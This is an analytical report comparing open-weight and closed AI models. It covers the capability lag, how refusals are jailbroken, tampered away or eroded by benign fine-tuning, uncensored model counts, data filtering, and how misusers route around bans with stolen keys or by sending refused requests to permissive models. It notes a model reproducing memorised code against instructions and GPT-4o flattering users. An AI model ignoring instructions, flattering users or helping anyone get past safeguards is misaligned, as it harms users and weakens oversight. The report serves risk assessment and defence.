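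- The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of its 13 multi-stage attacks at least once each, the best result it had recorded for an open model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular had seen closed models begin the same progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, about eight months earlier.

Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 used code it remembered from training, which could distort such comparisons. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. The model had seen much of the original code in training, and its memory of that code contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. It repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when told not to. Closed models also use remembered code, so this doesn't necessarily favour open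 ones. But public material about a test has had more time to enter a later model's training data, which could make the lag look shorter than it is.

#### Is the lag shrinking?

AISI's figures suggest that the lag is shrinking, but Epoch AI's don't. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, put the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months, up slightly from Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months. Mozilla's report also puts Chinese open models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The lag appears to be somewhat longer in hacking than in general ability. The best-supported conclusion is that the lag has stayed within several months, with no reliable trend.

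Closed models have also kept improving. AISI has since built a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted attack route. On December 1, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards switched off, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. If open models followed 4 to 7 months after that announcement, they would solve it between April and July 2027. They might do so sooner, because the lag is measured from a closed model's release, not from AISI's announcement, or much later if this improvement is harder to copy than earlier ones.

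### Biology

Hacking results can't show when open models will become dangerous in biology. A developer can let a model practise hacking millions of times and check automatically whether each attempt worked, but checking whether instructions for growing a virus work may take a laboratory and several weeks. AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities.

There seem to be no comparable public estimates of the lag in biology, but there is good evidence about when closed models became useful. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, leading models overtook people with biology PhDs on open-ended questions in early 2024 and began to write workable laboratory instructions late that year. The report also describes a study in which non-experts tried to write instructions for viral recovery (producing a live virus in the laboratory). Those who used leading AI models had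 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those who used only the internet.

Odds are the ratio of successes to failures, so if 10% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 34% of the AI group did, not 47%. AISI doesn't say that these people could have carried out the plan, which takes equipment and practical skill, but it has confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written instructions work.

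Open models probably reached some of these abilities in 2025. AISI's trends report, using other organisations' data, puts the general lag at four to eight months. Counting from late 2024, open models would have been able to write workable laboratory instructions around the middle of 2025. The small gap between gpt-oss and OpenAI's best closed model on a biology test suggests almost no lag, though a knowledge test can miss differences in how well models help someone through a long experiment.

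### Why the lag is short

Followers don't have to repeat all of the leaders' work. Moonshot published a technical report along with Kimi K3's weights, according to TechInformed, so other developers can read how it built the model and start from the finished weights. Even when a leading company publishes nothing, its product shows that an ability is possible. Methods and chips also improve, which makes it cheaper to reach the same ability later. For example, if the cost of training a model to a certain level halved every six months, a company a year behind would pay a quarter of what the leader paid.

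Developers can also train for a specific ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model two months after GLM-5.2, so a large gain in hacking ability can come without a long wait for a new generation of models. Z.ai also worked with universities and Chinese security companies, using GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 confirmed flaws in 269 software projects, which defenders can now fix.

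#### Copying from closed models

Followers can also catch up faster through distillation, which means training their models on a closed model's answers. This gives them many of the benefits of the closed developer's research for the price of the tokens. Buyers of assured models may therefore be paying for research that also improves unassured ones.

The disputed cases involve copying a competitor's model without permission. Lebovic (2026) notes in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that Anthropic and the White House have accused Chinese developers of this. A White House memorandum of April 23 described "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, later accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

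The accusation against Moonshot remains unproven. Anthropic can look for suspicious accounts in its records, but outsiders can't easily check what it finds. Similarities in writing style or test scores would be weaker evidence, because many models are trained on the same public text, including text generated by other AI models.

The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 is much better at general work than at hacking. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks, so a company that copied Claude's answers would get many examples of programming but very few of hacking. AISI and CAISI's results fit this explanation, but they also fit the simpler one that Moonshot never trained Kimi K3 to hack. If The Decoder is right, safeguards on a closed model also protect against people who use other models, by keeping dangerous answers out of the data that other developers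 copy. GLM-5.3 shows that this protection is limited, because a developer can still build hacking skill by having its model practise.

The White House memorandum also said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic thinks this was true until early 2026 but no longer always holds, and gives GLM 5.1's hacking ability as a counterexample. A company that starts by copying a model can then do its own training, so the original's performance doesn't limit the copy's.

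### What is a lag worth?

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. They can use the strongest closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a model of similar ability. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues.

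Users remain vulnerable to a known flaw until they install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested what an attacker could do before then. Mozilla publishes fixes in the source code of its Firefox browser before sending them to users in an update. GLM-5.3 used these fixes to identify the flaws and build attacks on six recent versions of Firefox. If a victim simply loaded a web page, the attacker could read files and steal saved passwords. The work took about $1,000 of computing.

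More fixes can therefore give attackers more clues. An extra month to prepare greatly helps a company that installs updates overnight, but does very little for a hospital with an old machine that staff are afraid to update. Z.ai's two-week delay before releasing GLM-5.3's weights would have helped only organisations that could act that quickly.

The value of a lag also depends on how fast AI improves. AISI estimated in its trends report that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling at least every eight months. At that rate, a four-month lag means closed models can handle tasks 1.4 times as long as open models can, and a seven-month lag means 1.8 times as long. If the doubling time fell to four months, those ratios would rise to 2 and 3.4. The same lag in months could then give defenders using the best closed models a much larger advantage.

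For many would-be attackers, the date when an open model gains an ability matters more than how far it lags behind closed models, because a closed model that refuses their requests doesn't help them, however long it has had the ability. The same is true in biology, where CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive questions than US models do. An open model could be the first to give a novice a useful answer, even if closed models had been able to give it for a year.

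The lag would shrink if leading developers slowed down and their followers didn't. Suppose closed models are due to gain a certain ability in January and open ones in June. If the leaders take a three-month break first, closed models gain it in April, and the lag falls from five months to two. Open models still gain it in June, so the danger arrives no sooner, but defenders have three fewer months to prepare using the stronger closed model. Followers who rely heavily on distillation would be delayed too, because they would have nothing new to copy. Those who can progress by having their own models practise might barely slow down.

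## What happens to safeguards once a model is downloaded and fine-tuned?

An open-weight model that has caught up with closed models at hacking is much less useful to a criminal if it refuses to help. But the company hosting a closed model applies many of its safeguards, while a downloaded model is hosted by whoever runs it.

| Safeguard | Closed model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Filters on requests and answers | The host applies them to every customer | The user decides whether to run any |
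| Monitoring and bans | The host can notice abuse and close the account | The developer can't see how anyone uses the model |
| Trained-in refusals | Users can sometimes talk their way past them | Users can also train them away |
| Fixes | The host updates the model for everyone | Users get a fix only if they install it |
| Withdrawal | The host can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |

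In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI couldn't have done the same with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

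A developer can control access to a model for a while before publishing its weights, as Z.ai did for two weeks with GLM-5.3. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to be registered for as long as they use the models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

A careful user can replace some of the safeguards missing from a downloaded model. Mistral, a French developer, has released Shieldstral, a small open model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But a filter like this works only if the user chooses to run it, which a hospital might well do and a scammer wouldn't.

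### The US government's test of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) measured how well the model's trained-in refusals work before anyone tampers with them. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without extra filters, as a firm hosting its own copy might. It tested the US models with their developers' filters on, because that is how the public gets them. The comparison therefore covers all the safeguards a user would face, not just refusal training.

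CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model at its release, with overall abilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but it did much worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI wrote itself and the models couldn't have seen in training.

The results on safeguards and security were mixed:

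- **Openly malicious hacking requests.** CAISI wrote 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still did so when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get past refusals. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
- **Building attacks.** CAISI gave the model ten ExploitBench tasks, with up to 300 turns for each. GLM-5.2 never refused.
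- **Sensitive biology questions.** GLM-5.2 answered more of these than the US models did, and in more detail, but fewer than the other Chinese models did. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct.
- **Hijacking.** An attacker can hide instructions in an email, calendar entry or document in the hope that an AI agent will read and obey them. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind, and none worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open models but not as long as the US closed ones.

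The hijacking result is good news for a firm that wants a cheap model to handle its email, since the firm would be the victim of a hijacking. The other results concern harm to outsiders, and there GLM-5.2 seems to have responded more to the stated purpose of a request than to the work involved. That stops people who state a criminal purpose but may not stop those who hide it. Refusing all such work, however, would hamper security staff, who build attacks to test their own systems.

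CAISI describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it didn't test copies with the refusals removed.

#### A second test with a starker result

In August the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

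The type of task probably explains most of the difference between SaferAI's result and CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious requests. CAISI's 30 requests were single messages that openly stated a bad purpose. CAISI's ten attack-building tasks were closer to SaferAI's, and GLM-5.2 refused none of those either. The UK's AISI also found its hacking tests of recent open models "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but not persistently.

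Where the model runs can also affect test results. CAISI used its own servers and warned that tests of Z.ai's public service might give different results. A public service can add filters on top of the model's own refusals, so a test of it should normally find more refusals than CAISI did. Hosting is therefore a poor explanation for why SaferAI found none.

Closed models have weak safeguards too. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

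### Removing refusals on purpose

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. They scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

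Every model had at least one weakness that raised its harm score above 0.74. These models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Size didn't protect two larger models, with 32 billion and 70 billion parameters, which scored 0.88 and 0.93 in a preliminary test.

The requirement that a model keep 90% of its score matters because careless tampering can ruin a model. Without this requirement, one model's general score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model might comply with any request and still be little help to a criminal.

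Removing a model's safeguards is cheap compared with training the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 in computing costs. Llama 2 is old, and today's largest open models would cost more to modify, but only one person has to pay because everyone else can download the result.

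Removing refusals does more damage when the model knows more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's usable dangerous ability by multiplying two numbers:

usable dangerous ability = share of test questions on dangerous subjects answered correctly × share of harmful requests it complies with

As an invented example, suppose a small model answers 40% of questions correctly and a large one answers 80%. Each complies with 10% of harmful requests before tampering and 90% afterwards. If a model's score is its accuracy multiplied by its compliance rate, the small model's score rises from 0.04 to 0.36 and the large model's from 0.08 to 0.72, so tampering adds twice as much to the large model's score. Dombrowski and colleagues also found that tampering added more to the scores of larger models, in two families of models ranging from 0.5 billion to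 405 billion parameters.

A determined misuser therefore chooses between a closed model with safeguards and an open model without any. CAISI's refusal rates for the official GLM-5.2 would be the wrong input to the break-even formula for that person. They are more relevant to casual misusers, because even a removable safeguard may deter them.

### When a careful business weakens its own model

A business can also remove a model's refusals by accident. Suppose a bank downloads a model and fine-tunes it on thousands of ordinary examples of good customer service. None of the examples is harmful, but the fine-tuned model may comply with requests the original would have refused.

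In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight open chat models, using five sets of harmless training data, and tested each version on 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

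For 120 of these versions, they used a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. They made 15 such versions of each model:

| Model | Compliance before fine-tuning | Versions that got worse by 10 points or more | Compliance in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23–34% |
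| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13–36% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11–22% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |

The other 18 versions came from fine-tuning all the weights of two of the models. All 18 got worse, complying with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

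The type of data made a big difference. Three of the five sets taught the model to follow general instructions or write code, and 81 of the 90 versions trained on them got at least 10 points worse. The other two contained maths problems and medical exam questions, and only 3 of the 48 versions trained on them got that much worse. For example, Llama-3.1-8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. It began to give a plan after training on 1,600 general instructions, but still refused after training on the same number of maths problems.

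Fine-tuning on maths isn't reliably safe, though. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the same collection of maths problems, and reports a substantial loss of safety. The two experiments used different training settings and safety tests, which may explain the disagreement. Cao and colleagues also found that repeating the same training with a different random starting point changed the share of harmful requests the model complied with by as much as 26 percentage points. A business therefore can't tell from its data alone whether its model is still safe, and has to test the finished version.

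Accidental damage to safeguards is usually milder than deliberate damage. On Hossain and colleagues' scale, one Llama model averaged 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 0.85 for deliberate tampering.

The damage may also be repairable. Cao and colleagues applied a simple statistical test to the numbers that a model computes as it reads a request. In all 138 versions, the test still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but fine-tuning had weakened the link between this distinction and refusal. *RefusalGuard* describes a way of fine-tuning that protects this link, and models trained this way kept much more of their safety while still doing well at maths. A careful business could use a method like this if it knew about the problem.

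How much weakened safeguards matter depends on who can use the model. If a hospital's fine-tuned model only summarises notes for its own doctors, few of them will ask it for help with a crime. If the hospital puts the model behind a public chatbot, anyone can use it for whatever it no longer refuses. In both cases, an audit of the original model is weak evidence of how safe the hospital's version is.

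### How many modified models are there?

Many of the open-weight models people download have been modified. Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of the site's downloads, models with further general training for 16%, and compressed copies for 4%. Another 7% went to models that had been modified at least twice, so a buyer's model may be several modifications removed from anything the original developer tested.

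Most of these models are ordinary adaptations. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face for ones without safeguards, which their makers often call "uncensored". They found 11,598, or about 1.7%. The number of new ones rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of them as violating its content policy.

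These models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few popular models raise the average, since the top ten had at least 2.5 million downloads each. The total also includes early models such as GPT-J, which never had any refusals to remove. One person can download a model many times, so the number of people downloading them could be far smaller.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted models on Hugging Face whose safeguards someone had intentionally removed. It found 3,471 between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. Until November 2025, people published about 89 new models a month, not counting compressed copies. Then someone released a tool that automated the removal of safeguards, and the rate rose to about 338. The number of accounts producing these models grew from about 640 to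 more than 1,055.

One company sells access to uncensored models through its own service, so users don't need a computer that can run them. Prices start at $0.20 per million input tokens, a fifteenth of Kimi K3's input price.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing software, that use or recommend uncensored models. It classified 25% as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. People may want an uncensored model for fiction or security research, so we can't infer from the number of models how many criminals use them.

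These counts are rough. 10a Labs used an AI model to classify what it found, and no one checked the results. It searched only public pages on two sites, so it missed private copies. Many of the uncensored models are also fairly weak. About 41% have between 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than GLM-5.3's 320 billion. An earlier survey that 10a Labs cites found that uncensored models still refused about a quarter of unsafe requests.

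#### Why deleting a model doesn't get rid of it

Taking down one copy of a model leaves the others available. After 10a Labs had collected its data, one prolific account's Hugging Face page disappeared, along with the 936 compressed copies it had published, but other people's copies of its models remained available. However, three accounts produced 52% of compressed copies, so action against them could slow the spread of new models, though it wouldn't recover those already released.

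Image models have the same problem. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) studied a community on the message board 4chan that makes fake nude pictures of real people. Nearly all the pornographic models its members shared were on a single archive site. The sites that originally hosted these models had deleted 63% of them at least once, but people could still download them from the archive.

### Can a developer build safeguards that last?

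Some developers try to train models whose refusals survive tampering. Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences on three models each, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The most promising defence lowered one model's average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 but made no difference to the other two models. Two other defences badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities without making them safe.

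One defence that failed against the full attack worked better against a much weaker one, in which the attacker could do only a little training with very little harmful data. In that test, the defence cut a model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Defences like this might stop someone with little time or skill.

Developers also tend to overestimate these defences in their own tests. They often report that a defence survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. The best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite. A claim of tamper resistance is therefore weak evidence until outsiders have tried to break the defence.

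#### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

Another approach is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that a model without refusals has less to reveal. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They first searched the training documents for terms associated with biological weapons. For one version, they removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, or 8% to 9% of the total. For another, a second AI model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. This check took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

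The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on questions about biology relevant to weapons, with no measurable loss of other abilities. They stayed that way when O'Brien and colleagues attacked them by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens (roughly 225 million words) of the missing material over 10,000 training steps. They resisted at least ten times as much retraining as models with the existing defences the team tested.

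A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies it, for example through a search tool. Adding a second defence helped, but none of the defences tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents. The models were small and not very capable. The unfiltered one got only about half of a standard set of four-choice questions right.

Filtering hasn't always worked, either. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that it was ineffective for gpt-oss, and suggests that it works best for a whole field of science and less well for narrow topics. Filtering also does little to stop a model from being abusive or complying with harmful requests in general, since neither depends on specialist knowledge.

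Hacking may be the hardest case for filtering, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Filtering also can't remove a skill the developer deliberately adds later, as Z.ai did when it had GLM-5.3 practise hacking.

Two papers from 2026 try to improve on *Deep Ignorance*. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* removes individual passages instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the useful text. The paper acknowledges that information with both good and bad uses is hard to filter, but considers filtering safer than relying on refusals. It also finds that a developer could restore the missing knowledge fairly efficiently, perhaps for a version limited to vetted biologists. Restoring it would still be expensive for an attacker.

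*DETER* (2026) reports less encouraging results for filtering alone, using medical research as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. After training on only 100,000 tokens of medical text, about the length of a novel, the filtered model could predict such text as well as a model that had never been filtered. *DETER* adds a second step called suppression, which pushes the model away from the unwanted material during its original training. With suppression, matching the unfiltered model took about 2.1 million tokens, which is still only 0.01% of the text in the model's original training.

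*Deep Ignorance* found resistance to up to 300 million tokens of fine-tuning. This looks very far from *DETER*'s result, but the two papers used different tests. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* tested whether it could answer questions about dangerous biology. A model might pick up a field's style and vocabulary long before it learns the facts. Still, *DETER*'s result is a reason not to assume that 300 million tokens is a safe margin for other models and subjects.

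For now, filtering is the most promising way to make an open model's biology safeguards last. An attack then takes more resources but is still possible. There is no comparable result for hacking.

### Closed models that customers can fine-tune

Some companies let customers fine-tune a closed model without giving them the weights. Gomes argues that this undermines the case for restricting open models. In a GPT-3.5-era experiment, researchers weakened a closed model's safeguards through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service for less than $0.20. Regulation may also miss the problem, because the European Commission's guidelines give a company the duties of a model provider only if it modifies a model significantly, and removing safeguards takes far too little computing to count as significant.

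Toh and Jain reply that the host of a closed model can detect this kind of misuse and cut off access. Detection can fail, because an attacker can design training data to look innocent, as Hossain and colleagues note. But the host can also test the fine-tuned model before switching it on, filter its answers, and delete it if something goes wrong. Gomes is right that closed weights don't prevent tampering, but they make the damage much easier to contain.

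Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, which is a more awkward problem for buyers of assured models. Cao and colleagues made their 138 versions to represent what happens when a provider fine-tunes a model on a customer's harmless data. A hospital could buy an audited closed model, pay the seller to adapt it to the hospital's own records, and end up with a model that refuses harmful requests less reliably than the one the auditor tested. The contract would have to require the seller to repeat the safety tests after every round of fine-tuning.

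## Do people who misuse AI move to unassured models?

Many criminals still use closed models, even though anyone can download a model that somebody else has already modified to rarely refuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes spies, extortionists, scammers and propagandists who went to a lot of trouble to keep using Claude between December 2025 and August 2026. Some stole access from paying customers, and others used false identities or bought access from resellers. These are only the people Anthropic caught, and Anthropic could not have caught anyone who ran a downloaded model at home.

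### Why most known cases involve closed models

The host of a closed model can search its records for signs of abuse, but nobody can do that for a model on someone's own machine. Outsiders might learn of the misuse if police seize the computer, or if investigators find the model's name in malware. Counts of known cases therefore understate misuse of downloaded models, possibly by a lot.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people misuse AI, half of them with closed models and half with private copies of open ones. If the closed companies catch 20% of their misusers and outsiders learn about 1% of the others, there will be 100 known cases on closed models and 5 on private copies. About 95% of the known cases would involve closed models, even though misuse was evenly split. The correction is simple:

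true ratio of closed to private cases = known ratio × (share of private cases detected / share of closed cases detected)

In the example, 20 × (1% / 20%) gives the true ratio of 1. But nobody knows the real detection rates, so nobody can correct real data this way. Companies that host open models can search their records too, but the most detailed public reports come from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

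Those reports are also selective. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those that investigators had enough detail about. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second, though they say better detection may explain part of the rise. Anthropic likewise says that its September cases are its most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. Counting accounts can also overstate the number of people involved, since one propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts.

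People who misuse AI sometimes don't know which model they are using. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 requests from users of its Kimi models to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic also says a criminal group sold cheap "Claude" access that used a different model. Anthropic competes with Moonshot, and outsiders can't check its records. If Anthropic is right, asking misusers which model they used would miss some use of Claude and wrongly count some use of other models as Claude.

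### Hackers still want the best closed models

Hackers have built automated systems to sign up for premium AI accounts, pool them and replace the ones that get banned, according to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Both criminals and state-backed groups want this kind of anonymous access.

Others steal access to a model by taking an API key, a code that lets software use the model and bills the account's owner. Anthropic explains that a hacker can sell a stolen key or use it for free computing, and that it also hides the hacker because the activity appears to be the victim's. One French-speaking hacktivist spent a month attacking European political organisations using only stolen keys, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Another group tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, and none worked.

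All this effort suggests that hackers value the quality of closed models enough to put up with the safeguards. But a thief pays nothing for even the most expensive model, so the low price of an open one doesn't attract him. Hackers may also want the software around the model. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the people they studied had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. And some want a link to a well-known service that victims already trust, which a private copy of a model can't provide. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes criminals using shared conversations on ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok to trick people into installing malware.

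The best evidence that open models weren't good enough comes from Xanthorox, a product advertised to criminals as a custom AI that ran on its own machines. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that it actually ran on several commercial AI products, including Gemini, and shut down the accounts it could link to Xanthorox. The sellers had good reason to avoid companies that could cut them off, so they probably found it too hard to do without commercial models. Google also concluded that criminals struggle to build their own models and rely on mature ones.

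That is only one product, and the report appeared months before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Other toolmakers have chosen differently. 10a Labs found hundreds of explicitly malicious applications that use or recommend uncensored models.

#### Attacks with open-weight models

At least one documented attack used an open-weight model. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, described malware called LAMEHUG, which used Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for infected machines. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28. The attackers reached the model through Hugging Face's online service instead of running it themselves, so a host could have cut them off.

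In other cases, the kind of model the attackers used is unknown. Google Threat Intelligence Group caught criminals planning to exploit a previously unknown software flaw against many victims at once. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them, because their code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini and doesn't name another. Either another company's closed model or a downloaded one could have written the code.

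Almost all of this evidence dates from before September 2026. A hacker who chose Claude in January was comparing it with much weaker open models than those available now. GLM-5.3 may already have changed which model hackers choose, and the reports published so far would barely show it.

#### What a host learns when misusers stay

Misuse of a closed model is easier to stop and to learn from. Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, Android malware that relied on Gemini to operate infected phones. Anthropic used what it saw of the hackers' work to warn victims and inform the authorities. If the same people had used private copies of a model, they might have done as much damage without anyone learning how.

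A company that blocks a request may therefore lose information it would have gained by watching the user. But watching is acceptable only if the company can step in before anyone gets hurt. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic now blocks some hacking requests as they arrive, and sends defenders who need similar help through a verification programme.

### Moving only the requests that a model refuses

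People who misuse AI can use different models for different requests. In May 2026, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus spread more easily. The request came through a platform that sold AI access to dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. When Claude refused a sensitive request, the platform could send it to a competitor's model. The platform's developers later wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude at all.

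Anthropic doesn't say whether the more permissive models were open or closed. It also doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm, since such research can help people develop vaccines too. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but the platform's operator returned within days.

A misuser can therefore keep using Claude and still get most of the dangerous help from a permissive model. If Claude answers 95 of a project's 100 requests and the permissive model answers the five dangerous ones, Claude's safeguards will seem to Anthropic to have worked. Anthropic can't adjust the break-even formula for this, because it never sees the other model's answers.

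Another researcher, who was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals, stayed with Claude but had to use weaker models because Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger ones. Over several weeks the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited help, mostly with clerical work, data analysis and study design.

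In that case, the safeguards seem to have reduced the danger without driving the researcher away. It is a little surprising that the researcher stayed, because by May 2026 some open models were probably more capable than Haiku 4.5. Perhaps the researcher preferred a familiar service, or was also using an open model and Anthropic couldn't tell.

In another of the September cases, a defence researcher in China used Claude to write software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected the software to a different model running on an internal network. Banning the Claude account would have slowed the project, but the researcher could have continued with the other model.

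### Sexual images

People who use AI to make sexual images of children seem to have started with open models, so they had no need to move. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such images and gets them removed, published *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery*. The charity's analysts found that users of one dark-web forum had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. They assessed 11,108 of these and judged that 2,978 broke UK law. The foundation warned that offenders could legally download everything they needed and then make images offline, where nobody could detect them.

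Unlike hackers, these offenders lose little by using a model a few months behind the best closed one, because an ordinary home computer can produce a convincing image. The major closed services try to refuse their requests, and an offender who keeps trying risks leaving evidence of a serious crime with a company that may report it. Better safeguards on an assured image model would therefore have almost no effect on offenders who already work offline.

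People who make fake sexual images of specific adults also mostly use downloadable models, at least if they are willing to look for them. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for imitating identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022, and 96% of the variants depicted women. Download counts are only a rough guide to use.

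But closed models can attract large numbers of casual users if their safeguards are weak. xAI's Grok could edit photographs inside the social network X, and around the start of 2026 people used it to undress women in pictures. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, as well as images showing nudity.

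Free image models had been available for more than three years by then. Some of Grok's users might already have been making such pictures, but it seems unlikely that most had installed a model to do it. Convenience probably matters a great deal to casual misusers. Filters on a popular closed service can therefore prevent a lot of abuse even though determined people can get around them.

### Fraud and propaganda

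Scammers have little reason to leave closed models, because much of what they ask for looks harmless. In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, who had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation scams.

Anthropic describes a larger operation in which a Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented characters powered by Claude sent about 2.36 million messages, and at least 25,000 people talked to them. The apps advertised the service as fully human. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled, because its instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app.

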